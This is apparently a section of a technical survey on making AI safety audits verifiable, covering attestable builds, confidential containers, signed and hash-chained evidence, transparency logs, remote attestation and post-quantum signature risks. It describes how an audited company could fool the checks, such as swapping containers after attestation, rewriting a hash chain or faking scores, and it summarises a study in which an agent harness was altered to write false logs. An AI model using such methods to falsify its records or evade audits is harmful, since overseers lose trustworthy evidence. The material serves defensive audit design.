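| NeoVim, a text editor | 184.9 s | 167.3 s | 311.7 s |
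| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| All eleven projects in a row | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |

NeoVim built faster in the enclave, probably because the enclave keeps all its files in memory. Overall, the enclave added 14% to build time, or 62% with the hardened sandbox. Either overhead is small for an audit that builds its software once.

The auditor now has to trust the hardware and the image that does the building. If the company could supply its own build image, it could supply one that signs false records. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first such image reproducible, but left that for later work. Arko and Asad (2026) have since done it in *Kettle*, which describes a system for attestable builds developed by their employer, Confidential.ai. Anyone can rebuild Kettle's image from public source code and check its launch measurement. The company can also check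 the build enclave and then send its source code over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, so the machine's owner never sees the code.

Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox, which makes it a weaker choice when the company being audited writes the build scripts. Arko and Asad also point out that Git, which developers use to store versions of source code, identifies each version with the broken hash function SHA-1. A company could therefore, in principle, give a clean version and a malicious one the same identifier. Kettle makes this harder by recording two linked Git hashes, and they suggest hashing every source file with SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-256) to rule it out.

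The company can combine the two methods by running a reproducible build in enclaves from several manufacturers and comparing the results. If the results match, the auditor can rely on the program as long as at least one of the manufacturers is sound, without having to decide which. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes a longer-term alternative that replaces the enclave with a mathematical proof that a particular compiler turned this source code into this program.

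### Checking a confidential container

Once the auditor knows the right image, it still has to establish that the company ran it. A confidential container runs inside a confidential virtual machine. The launch measurement covers the virtual machine's operating system and a program called the guest agent, which starts containers when software outside the enclave requests them. The measurement does not cover the containers, because they arrive after it is taken.

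*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes how a machine's owner could start the agreed container, wait until an outside party has accepted the attestation report, and then load another container that opens the system to attack. The paper's solution, which Microsoft uses in its Azure cloud, is a policy that lists everything the guest agent may do. The policy gives the hash of each image layer, the order of the layers, the command that starts each container and the container's environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts).

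Before the virtual machine starts, the host puts the policy's hash into a field of the attestation report that nobody can change afterwards. The host then passes the policy itself to the virtual machine, where software hashes it again and compares the result with the field. The guest agent then checks every request against the policy and blocks any it doesn't allow. The policy identifies each layer by a root hash, so the operating system can verify the files as it reads them and the host can't swap them on disk.

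The auditor makes three comparisons:

1. The launch measurement must equal the reference value for the expected virtual machine. This shows that a genuine guest agent is enforcing the policy.
2. The policy hash in the report must equal the hash of the policy that the auditor expects.
3. The image digest in that policy must equal the digest of the image that the auditor rebuilt or otherwise approved.

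The order matters, because an altered guest agent could ignore its policy, and then the hash of the policy would be worthless.

The auditor also has to read the whole policy, since a policy can name the right image and still let someone manipulate the test. For example, if the policy lets the company choose any environment variables, the company could start the approved image with the chatbot's safety filter set to "strict" for the test. If the policy allows arbitrary commands inside the container, someone could edit the log of answers. Johnson and colleagues found that the policy added less than 1% to running time, on top of an average of 13% for the enclave on a standard set of processor tests.

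This arrangement puts the whole container system inside the enclave, so the auditor has to trust more software. *Arca* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common open-source version, Confidential Containers, for this reason. Its design puts a separate enclave inside each container and keeps the software that manages containers outside. But with Intel TDX or AMD's equivalent, each enclave still holds an entire operating system, so the trusted computing base is smaller but still large.

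### When the company keeps the code secret

So far the auditor has been able to work out the reference values independently, by rebuilding the image from public source code or, if only the image is public, by hashing it. If the company keeps both secret, it has to supply the hash, and the auditor can confirm only that something with that hash is running.

Trask and colleagues offer a partial remedy. The company shows most of its code and hides the secret parts, and a tool checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can use the network. This stops hidden code from leaking the auditor's prompts. The check does not show whether a hidden grading program counts correctly.

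*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes examining the secret code without showing it to the auditor. It uses two enclaves that run public software. A build enclave compiles the code, as in Hugenroth and colleagues' design, and a checking enclave runs automated checks on the same code.

1. The company gives its source code and build settings to both enclaves. The build enclave returns the finished program and a certificate with the hashes of the source code, the settings and the program. The checking enclave returns a certificate with the same first two hashes, the list of checks and their results.
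2. The company installs the finished program in the enclave where it will run.
3. The company sends the auditor the two certificates, but neither the source code nor the program.
4. The auditor asks the running enclave for an attestation report, which contains the program's hash.
5. The auditor works out the build enclave's launch measurement from its public software and checks the build certificate against it.
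6. The auditor does the same for the checking enclave and its certificate.
7. The auditor compares the hashes in the two certificates with each other and with the running program's hash.

Suppose the company keeps the program that serves its chatbot secret. With invented hashes, the last step might look like this:

| Evidence | Source code | Build settings | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build certificate | 7c1e… | 40ab… | e95d… |
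| Checking certificate | 7c1e… | 40ab… | not included |
| Report from the running enclave | not included | not included | e95d… |

The matching hashes show that the running program came from the same source code that passed the checks. If the company had one version checked and installed another, either the source code hashes or the program hashes would differ. The build settings have to match too, because the same source code can produce different programs. For example, a setting might leave out the safety filter.

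The auditor learns only hashes, the list of checks and the results. The company should salt the hash of a short settings file, because the auditor might otherwise guess the file's contents.

The company can reuse the certificates every time it installs the same program. If the chip manufacturer withdraws its approval of old firmware because of a security flaw, the company has to rebuild the program to obtain new certificates. Unless the build is reproducible, the rebuilt program may have a different hash, in which case the company also has to replace the running program.

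### What Imamura built

Imamura implemented only the checking enclave. The prototype takes a Python script and runs two checks inside an Intel SGX enclave, which holds a single program. One check confirms that the script is valid Python, and the other uses Bandit, a free tool that searches Python code for common security mistakes. The enclave hashes the results together with the script's hash, and the processor signs the resulting hash. The paper reports no running times.

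The prototype has no build enclave and no software for the auditor's side, so nobody has yet used it to link a check to a running program. The checking enclave's software must also be open to inspection. The prototype uses Gramine, whose official release Wilde and colleagues could reproduce only with its developers' help. Imamura would also accept a public program that the auditor can hash without rebuilding, but then the auditor again trusts a program that nobody has matched to its source code.

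Bandit would warn about a script that runs commands from untrusted input, but not about a grading program that marks every answer harmless, because that isn't a security mistake. To check the grader, an auditor could ask for the enclave to run the hidden program on 200 answers that people have already labelled and report how often its labels match theirs. Auditors should specify such checks in advance, since the company chooses which certificates to show.

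### Compilers and files that arrive later

All these methods assume a trustworthy compiler. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a malicious compiler that inserts a backdoor into a particular program and the same behaviour into any new copy of itself, even one built from clean source code. Reproducible builds alone don't solve this, because everyone who uses the bad compiler gets the same bad program. An auditor can use a second compiler to check how the suspect one was compiled, but the auditor must be able to trust that second compiler.

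Hugenroth and colleagues include the compiler in the build enclave's image, so the launch measurement covers it. The measurement doesn't reveal whether a compiler is malicious, but if someone later discovers that it is, the records show which programs it built, and their users can reject them.

An image digest covers only the files in the image, not those the program fetches after it starts. If the grading program downloads the newest version of a library each time it runs, two tests with the same digest can use different code. The simplest solution is to put every library in the image and block the network. Otherwise, the operating system can log the hash of each file the program opens, and the auditor can compare the log with a list of approved files. Neither method detects changes made directly to the program in memory during the run.

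This often applies to the model's weights, because developers tend to keep such a large file outside the image. Imamura's remedy resembles Laminator's. An open-source server program inside the enclave hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. The auditor can trust the hash because they have already verified the program that computed it.

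## Signed evidence and tamper-evident logs

After the test software computes the hashes and the score, the results may pass through a file server, an engineer's laptop and the company's legal department before they reach the auditor. Digital signatures let the auditor detect changes made along the way. To detect old or missing results, the auditor also needs a few more fields in the signed file and a record that the company can't rewrite.

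### What a signature shows

A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the secret key approved exactly these bytes, so it reveals only changes made afterwards.

A signature lets an auditor detect changes made to evidence after it was signed, but not before. Suppose a test finds 61 harmful answers. If the test machine signs the result and a manager then changes 61 to 16, the signature no longer matches and the auditor notices. If an engineer changes the count before the machine signs it, the signature is valid even though the score is false.

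The value of a signature depends on who can use the key. If the key sits in a file on the test machine, every administrator of that machine can copy it and sign anything. The company can limit access by keeping the key in a processor that lets only approved software use it, which is how remote attestation works. The auditor should also get the public key separately, for example in the audit contract. Otherwise, someone who intercepts the signed results could change the score, sign it with a new key and send the matching public key.

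A signature is useful even if the company holds the key and is dishonest, because the company can't later deny that it reported 1.6%. If a former employee produces the original log, the auditor can compare it with the signed false statement.

### One evidence message

Suppose the test software sends the auditor a signed message after every 100 prompts, which makes ten messages in all. The seventh might look like this, with invented hashes:

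```
nonce:              83f1c09a…
sequence number:    7 of 10
previous message:   b20e…
time:               2026-12-04 02:14:09 UTC
weights:            9c4d…
tokenizer:          51aa…
prompts:            e07b…
test code, grader:  3f68…
libraries:          7742…
settings and seed:  d91c…
answers 601-700:    a6f3…
harmful answers:    8 of 100
signature:          c15e…
```

Each field lets the auditor make a different comparison.

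| Field | What the auditor checks | What this catches |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | It matches the message and the company's public key | Someone edited the score on the way |
| Hashes of the model, prompts, code and settings | They equal the agreed hashes | The company tested another model or used a more lenient grader |
| Score and hash of the answers | The answers have this hash, and counting the harmful ones gives this score | Someone later deleted harmful answers from the log |
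| Nonce | It equals the number the auditor sent | The company sent last spring's message again |
| Time | It falls between the sending of the nonce and the arrival of the message | A clock is wrong, or the message is older than it should be |
| Sequence number | Each number from 1 to 10 appears once | A batch is missing, repeated or out of place |
| Hash of the previous message | It equals the auditor's own hash of that message | A batch comes from a different run |

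The order of the batches can matter. If the safety filter crashed at prompt 800, most of the harmful answers would fall in the last two batches, and an auditor who received the batches in a different order might not see that those answers had a common cause. Without the words "of 10", the company could also drop the last two batches, and the remaining eight would look like a complete test.

The nonce shows only that somebody signed the message after the auditor chose the nonce, so a company that holds the signing key could add the new nonce to last spring's answers and sign the result today. To prevent this, the auditor can make the test depend on the nonce. For example, the nonce could determine which 1,000 prompts the software draws from a pool of 5,000. On average, only 200 of them would be among last spring's 1,000 prompts, so the company would lack most of the answers unless it had already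 run the whole pool.

### Why the owner of a hash chain can rewrite it

Because each message contains the hash of the previous one, the messages form a hash chain. If mᵢ is the content of message i, its hash is

hᵢ = H(i, mᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Changing message 3 changes h₃. Message 4 contains h₃, so h₄ changes as well, and so do all the later hashes up to h₁₀, the head of the chain. Anyone who alters message 3 and leaves the rest alone breaks the link to message 4.

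*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library, published in July, that keeps such a chain for work done with AI. Each entry records one event, such as a source document, a model's answer or a person's approval, and points to the earlier events it relied on. A reviewer can start from a conclusion and follow the pointers back to the evidence. If a document is confidential, the entry can store just the document's hash.

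In a test with 10,000 events, recording took 22.42 microseconds per event, 93 times as long as adding the same events to an ordinary list (0.24 microseconds). Even so, recording would add only about 22 milliseconds to a test of 1,000 prompts. Checking the whole chain took 12 milliseconds for 1,000 events and 1.21 seconds for 100,000. Nakrani calls the recording time per event effectively constant, although it rose from about 27 to 39 microseconds between 10,000 and 100,000 events.

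Nakrani also altered 2,000 chains by editing an event, swapping two events, deleting one or inserting a forged one, and the check detected every alteration. As the paper acknowledges, this follows from how a hash chain works, so the trial mostly confirms that the code works correctly. A hash chain reveals a deletion only when other events follow the deleted one. A chain that has lost its last few entries is still valid, so the auditor has to know how long it should be to detect the loss.

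A worse problem is that whoever holds the whole chain can recompute it. The company could change message 3 and calculate new hashes for messages 4 to 10, and the new chain would pass every check. Rewriting involves the same hashing as checking, so rewriting a log of 1,000 events would take around 12 milliseconds. Signatures don't help if the company has the key, because it can sign the new messages too. Nakrani says that AuditWeave can't detect such a rewrite by itself and leaves the solution, an anchor outside the company, to future work.

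### Anchoring the chain outside the company

The simplest anchor is the auditor's own copy of the head. If the company sends h₃ after the third batch, it can't go back and change that batch after the eighth goes badly, because the new chain would give a different h₃. Frequent anchoring leaves the company less time to rewrite entries. It also exposes abandoned runs, since the auditor would hold heads from a run that never finished, but it can't expose a run that the company never logs.

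The auditor's copy may not convince a regulator or a court, because they would have to trust the auditor. A timestamp service offers more independent evidence. The company sends the service a hash of the signed message, and the service adds the time and signs both without seeing the message. The timestamp shows that the message was signed by that time, and the nonce shows that it was signed after the auditor sent the nonce.

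A transparency log publishes its entries. The log's operator arranges the hashes of all entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes a signed root. The company can submit just the hash of a message, and outsiders can't guess the contents from the hash as long as the nonce stays private.

Such a log provides two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. The auditor checks it in the same way as one shard of a dataset, but compares the result with the root that the operator published. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

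A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the log has four entries on Monday and eight on Friday. Friday's root is the hash of Monday's root joined to a second hash, which covers entries 5 to 8. The operator sends the auditor the second hash. The auditor joins it to the Monday root that it saved and hashes the pair, and the result should equal Friday's root. If the operator had altered or removed entry 3 in the meantime, the result would not match. Other log sizes can need a few more hashes.

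The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to the auditor and the other to everyone else. Each would pass its own consistency checks. To catch this, users can compare the roots they received or ask independent witnesses to sign each root. The audited company shouldn't run the log alone, for the same reason it shouldn't be the only one to hold the chain.

### A signed history of the model

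An auditor may want to know how the company made the model as well as how the model scored. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system, designed at Intel Labs, that records each step from the training data to the finished model.

Atlas hashes every input and output file at each step. The step runs inside an enclave, which signs these hashes together with a description of the hardware and software. The signed record also contains the hashes of the records for the input files. For example, suppose the company fine-tunes a public model and then tests the result. The test record contains the hash of the fine-tuning record, which lists the public model and the training data. If the company tested weights that did not come from the fine-tuning step, the weights' hashes in the two records won't match.

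Atlas keeps the records in an append-only Merkle tree, using a modified version of Rekor, an open-source transparency log for software. The checking program first compares signatures and file hashes with the expected values, then examines the evidence from the enclaves, then follows the records back as far as the auditor requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs, one with BERT, an older language model, and one with a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer, mostly because of writing the records. Saving earlier results for reuse and running checks in parallel cut checking time by up to half. They call these tests preliminary. The tests measured speed and did not include attacks on the system.

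Atlas also assumes that the log operator is honest. In the prototype, the checking program is part of the component that collects records on the training machine. For an audit, the auditor would need to run its own checker and demand consistency proofs.

### A second record

An outside anchor fixes a record's contents at a certain time but doesn't make them true. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. A program called a harness runs the tools for the model and usually also logs what happened.

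The researchers examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Thirteen have no append-only log. The other three write their own, and one of these adds a checksum that it also computes itself. A language model judged each framework from its source code and had to quote the relevant lines. A second model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that met the standard.

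Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the records of aider, a programming agent, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

Logs can also lose content without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply if the model requests several actions at once, and then records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of its 28 runs in one set of tests. Of 365 unaltered records from several harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

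The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people to tell the altered records from the originals, but careful reading was not enough. They also tried having a sandbox around the harness keep its own ledger of the messages to and from the model and the programs that ran. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating entries missing from the record as omissions and entries missing from the ledger as fabrications.

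| Who or what checked | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Comparison with the ledger | 97% (64 of 66) | 0% (0 of 84) |

The last row comes from different runs, for which the researchers set all the rules before any record existed. In another test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations to records in five formats. The ledger seems accurate, since the model provider's stored copies of the same calls matched it byte for byte.

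The researchers controlled the sandbox in these experiments. In an audit that the company runs itself, the company would normally control the sandbox too, and could write the same falsehood in both records. The second record therefore has to come from a source the company doesn't control. If the chatbot runs on another firm's model, that firm may have its own copy of the answers. Otherwise, the auditor could place a small relay program between the test software and the chatbot to send the auditor a salted hash of every answer. The relay would have to run on the auditor's computer or in an enclave so that the company couldn't alter it.

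### How long a signature lasts

An auditor may need its evidence years later, for example if someone sues the company in 2031 over harm that the chatbot caused. A signature is good evidence only while nobody can work out the secret key from the public one. If a mathematical advance or a large quantum computer makes that possible, a forger can sign a false report and give it any date, so the signature alone would no longer show whether a report dated 2026 was genuine.

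Hardware evidence has this problem too. The chips sign their reports with ECDSA, a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. Intel's SGX enclaves use the standard 256-bit curve P-256 (Intel, 2025), and Intel specifies the same curve for TDX reports. AMD's chips use the larger P-384, which is listed as the signing algorithm in *abi.go*, part of a Google library for checking AMD reports. A sample certificate in IETF's *amd key distribution service*, valid until April 2032, shows that AMD certifies a chip's key with RSA, an older signature algorithm that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. For NVIDIA's GPUs, the auditor should read the algorithm from the certificates that accompany each report.

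These details have become more urgent since Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in unnamed algorithms on 5 December 2026. The companies confirmed in a joint statement that the US government was referring to these discoveries in its announcement on 2 December, which came with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA) on which algorithms to replace.

*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) notes that the NSA tells organisations to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. The advisory accepts P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits as temporary substitutes where newer algorithms aren't available. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and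 takes the continued approval of RSA as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

Others have offered only hints. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, though cryptographers may use "broken" even when an attack is impractical. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

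If Valsorda is right, Intel's attestation reports are exposed and AMD's are safer for now. An ordinary company probably still can't forge a report. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used system. But attacks tend to get easier, and an audit file may have to last ten years.

An auditor can protect that file now without knowing which algorithm is weak:

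1. Check every signature on arrival, and save the certificates and the manufacturer's current list of withdrawn keys with the evidence.
2. Hash the whole collection and put the hash in a transparency log.
3. Have a timestamp service sign the hash with one of the newer US post-quantum standards.
4. Repeat the timestamp before its own algorithm becomes doubtful.

Someone able to forge P-256 signatures in 2032 could make a report dated December 2026, but could not place its hash under a log root that many people had saved in 2026. This protection starts only when the auditor records the hash. If somebody could already forge P-256 signatures by then, the log could contain a forgery with a correct date.

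The company can start signing its own evidence messages with a post-quantum algorithm right away, because that only requires new software. Two candidates are ML-DSA and the hash-based standard SLH-DSA, which produces larger signatures. In November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, but MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that independent cryptographers found it far short of breaking the standard as used.

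Attestation reports will take longer to move to post-quantum signatures. A program in an enclave could sign with ML-DSA, but the report that ties its key to the hardware would still carry an elliptic-curve signature. Savage (2026), a Red Hat engineer, estimated in the mid-2026 talk *Q-Day survival guide* that users would have to replace all current hardware for confidential containers within two to four years. Savage found no public timetable from AMD for its attestation keys or from NVIDIA for confidential computing. In *Securing the Future*, Intel commits to post-quantum cryptography on all new platforms by 2030.

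In October 2026 the US standards agency NIST decided to deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms of every approved size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). On 3 December it promised a faster timetable but gave no new dates (Biometric Update, *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*). Nobody has publicly confirmed which algorithms the discoveries weaken or how much computing power an attack needs, so an auditor can't yet say how long a P-256 signature made in 2026 will be worth keeping.

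## Remote attestation: how hardware vouches for the software that ran

A signed score is weak evidence if the company's staff can use the signing key. Remote attestation keeps the key inside the processor, out of their reach, and the processor uses it only to sign statements about the software it loaded. An auditor can learn from such a statement which program the company's machine started and, if the program follows certain rules, that it produced the 1.6%.

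### From a key in the chip to a signed report

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334, an informational document and not a binding standard. The main roles it defines apply to the chatbot test as follows.

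| Role | What it does | In the chatbot test |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The company's machine |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes of acceptable software | The auditor, if it rebuilt the software |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The auditor, or a service it trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The auditor |

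Each chip derives its signing key from a secret its manufacturer put there. On AMD's processors the key also depends on the version of the security firmware, so a signature shows which version the chip was running (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*). The manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. The auditor stores the manufacturer's root key in advance and follows the chain of certificates from the root to the chip.

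When a computer starts, its software loads in layers, and each layer hashes the next before starting it. In Birkholz and colleagues' example, a program in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, which then hashes and loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The hash has to come first because a malicious bootloader, once running, could report the hash of an honest one. Nothing hashes the first layer, so the auditor has to trust the manufacturer for it.

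An enclave can start on a machine whose ordinary software the auditor does not trust at all. With Intel's TDX, it works like this:

1. The company's hypervisor, the program that creates and manages virtual machines, requests a confidential virtual machine and supplies its initial contents.
2. The TDX module, a piece of Intel software that the processor protects from the hypervisor, hashes those contents. This hash is the launch measurement.
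3. The virtual machine starts and does its work.
4. Software in the virtual machine requests a report and supplies up to 64 bytes of its own data. The processor combines these with the launch measurement and a hash of the TDX module, and adds an authentication code that nobody can compute without a secret in the processor.
5. The hypervisor carries the report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program in an enclave of its own. The quoting enclave checks the code and signs the report.
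6. The company sends the signed report to the auditor.

The company controls the hypervisor, so it could load different software or alter the report on the way to the quoting enclave. Different software would have a different launch measurement, and an altered report would fail the authentication code check.

Finally, the verifier compares the launch measurement with the reference value. If they match, the virtual machine started with exactly the expected software. A match helps only if the reference value came from the reviewed source code.

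The auditor can leave these checks to a verification service. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the company sends its report to the service, receives a signed result and passes that result to the auditor. In the background-check model, the auditor receives the report and forwards it to the service. In both models the auditor depends on the service's rules for what to accept, so it should read them. An auditor with the technical skill can check the report itself and have one fewer party to trust.

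### Tying the score to the report

The launch measurement identifies the software, but it can't contain a score that doesn't exist yet. The score goes into the 64 bytes that the software supplies, known as the free data field. Suppose the agreed test program finishes its 1,000 prompts and writes this record, with invented hashes:

```
nonce:              83f1c09a…
weights:            9c4d…
tokenizer:          51aa…
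prompts:            e07b…
settings and seed:  d91c…
answers:            4b70…
harmful answers:    16 of 1000
```

A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the field has room for only two. The program therefore hashes the whole record, puts that hash (say 27d8…) in the field and requests a report. The company sends the auditor the report, the record and the answers. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system for language models also puts its hashes in this field, along with the name of the task and the auditor's nonce.

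The auditor makes these checks in order:

| | What the auditor checks | What failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The certificates lead from the signing key to Intel's root key, and Intel has not withdrawn any of them | No genuine Intel chip signed the report, or Intel no longer trusts the key, for example because it leaked |
| 2 | The signature matches the report | Someone altered the report on the way |
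| 3 | The firmware and the TDX module are up to date | The chip is genuine but has a known security flaw |
| 4 | Debug mode is off | The hypervisor had access to the virtual machine's memory |
| 5 | The launch measurement equals the reference value | The company started a different program |
| 6 | The GPU's report is valid and belongs to the same machine | An unprotected GPU ran the model |
| 7 | The record's hash equals the free data field | Someone changed 61 to 16 after the test |
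| 8 | The nonce in the record is the one the auditor sent | The company sent last spring's report |
| 9 | The hashes of the weights, tokenizer, prompts and settings equal the agreed ones | The company tested another model or an easier list |
| 10 | The answers have the hash in the record, and a recount gives 16 | Answers are missing, or the grader miscounted |

The later checks are useful only if the fifth one passes, because the hardware signs the free data field without examining it. Sardar and colleagues note that the firmware on AMD's processors does not interpret the field at all. An engineer could invent 1,000 answers, write a short program that hashes a false record, and request a report from a genuine chip. The chip would sign the report, and only the comparison of launch measurements would fail.

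The approved program must also keep outside data out of the field. If it had a command that signed any text an operator typed in, a matching launch measurement would not help. Someone has to check the source code for such commands before the test.

A fresh nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not that the hashes in the record are. Birkholz and colleagues point out that software may collect a value long before it is signed, for example at startup. The test program should therefore hash the weights anew during each run. Many enclaves also have no trustworthy clock, so any timestamp in the record may come from the company's machine.

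The company can show the same report to a regulator or a customer, since anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature. But these readers did not choose the nonce, so they can't tell whether it was new. One alternative in the RFC is an epoch ID, a value that a distributor sends to everyone at regular intervals and that recipients can recognise as recent.

In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, producing the evidence from the processor and the GPU took 0.7 to 1.6 seconds in total. An audit could therefore produce a report after every 100 prompts with little added time.

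### What each kind of enclave vouches for

The main technologies differ in what the hardware hashes and whom the auditor has to trust.

| Technology | What it hashes | Software the auditor has to trust | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program's initial code and data | That program and its libraries | Intel's quoting enclave |
| Intel TDX | The initial contents of a virtual machine, and the TDX module | The virtual machine's whole operating system, and the TDX module | Intel's quoting enclave |
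| AMD SEV-SNP | The initial contents of a virtual machine | The virtual machine's whole operating system, and AMD's firmware | A security processor on the AMD chip |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | The enclave's image, with separate hashes for parts such as the kernel and the application | The software in the image, and Amazon's hypervisor | Amazon's hypervisor |
| NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode | The GPU's own firmware and settings | The GPU's firmware, and the driver on the processor's side | The GPU |

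SGX gives the auditor the least software to trust, because the operating system stays outside the enclave. But Chantasantitam and colleagues explain that a language model needs a GPU to run at a reasonable speed, and an SGX enclave doesn't extend to one. A confidential virtual machine can run an unmodified operating system and protect a GPU, but the auditor then has to trust millions of lines of code inside the enclave.

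The "initial contents" of a virtual machine may be little more than its firmware, which then loads an operating system from a disk that the company controls. If the firmware doesn't hash the operating system first, the launch measurement will match whatever the company puts on the disk. TDX has four registers for hashes of software that loads later. Software can't overwrite a register, but can only extend it:

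new value = H(old value, hash of the new item)

The final value depends on every item and on their order. The company sends a list of the items. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the result with the register in the signed report. Malicious software that loads after the operating system can't erase the hash that the operating system recorded for it.

With Nitro, the auditor trusts Amazon to supply the hardware and hypervisor and to run the data centre. This suits an audit of a company that rents Amazon's machines, because the company has no physical access to them. It suits an audit of Amazon much less, because Amazon would be signing evidence about itself. An Intel or AMD signature comes from a firm with no stake in the chatbot's score, but the audited company may own the building that houses the chip and so have physical access to it.

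### Joining the GPU's report to the processor's

Most of a large language model's computation runs on a GPU, which has its own memory and firmware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) studies a mode, introduced with NVIDIA's Hopper generation of chips, that extends the protected area from the CPU to the GPU. The GPU signs hashes of its start-up firmware, its fuses (settings fixed at the factory) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it.

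The GPU's report does not cover the driver itself. According to *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the processor's attestation has to cover it. The driver sets up the encrypted link to the GPU, so a malicious driver could leak the keys. The GPU's report doesn't identify the model either, so the software in the virtual machine hashes the weights before sending them to the GPU.

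An auditor can't just accept valid reports from a processor and a GPU, because they may come from different machines. A company could keep one confidential GPU to sign reports while an ordinary GPU with different weights answered the prompts. Sending the processor and the GPU the same nonce would not help, since the company could pass it to the confidential GPU.

The software in the virtual machine therefore has to make the connection:

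1. The driver and the GPU exchange keys when the virtual machine starts, and use them to encrypt their later traffic. The keys tie this traffic to a GPU that has proved its identity.
2. The software requests the GPU's report and checks it.
3. The software includes the GPU's report in the record that it hashes into the free data field.
4. The processor's report then covers the GPU's report too, and its launch measurement identifies the software that made the connection.

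Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device, and the part that collects the others' evidence the lead attester. Their example is a large network router in which one slot gathers evidence from the others.

Chantasantitam and colleagues used this arrangement in their tests. However, their formal proof treats the processor and GPU as a single trusted unit and does not model a company that swaps the GPU. They rely on the key exchange to rule out a swap.

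Verification services now check the two reports together. Intel's documentation describes a program that collects evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU and sends it to Intel. Intel checks the processor's part, NVIDIA checks the GPU's, and Intel returns one signed result. Intel recommends this over checking the GPU alone. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the certificate details that NVIDIA's check reports, including whether a certificate has expired or NVIDIA has revoked it.

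Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for such results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) includes a field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". An auditor should accept only "true". The result describes the machine at the moment the evidence was collected, so the company must not be able to plug in another GPU afterwards.

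The draft also assumes that GPUs don't pass confidential data directly to each other. Companies often split a large chatbot's model across several GPUs that do, so an auditor would need further evidence about the links between them.

### Tying the connection to the report

If the attestation report contains a record's hash, the company can send the record by ordinary email, because a changed record would not match the hash. The security of the connection matters more when the auditor sends secret prompts to an enclave, or asks it questions and relies on the answers as they arrive.

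Such connections normally use TLS, the protocol that protects websites. The two ends agree on a secret session key, and a certificate shows who operates the server. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid certificate and a valid attestation report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. For example, a company could forward the auditor's attestation request to a genuine enclave while the auditor's connection ended at an ordinary server. The auditor would receive a valid report, then send its secret prompts to a server where the company's staff can read them.

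The enclave can prevent this by creating the connection's key itself and putting a hash of the public key in the free data field. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) did this for SGX and placed the evidence inside the certificate, so the other side could check both without contacting Intel. Sardar and colleagues reported in 2026 that designs that attest during a connection's opening exchange can fail to tie the report to the traffic that follows, and recommended attesting after the connection is open.

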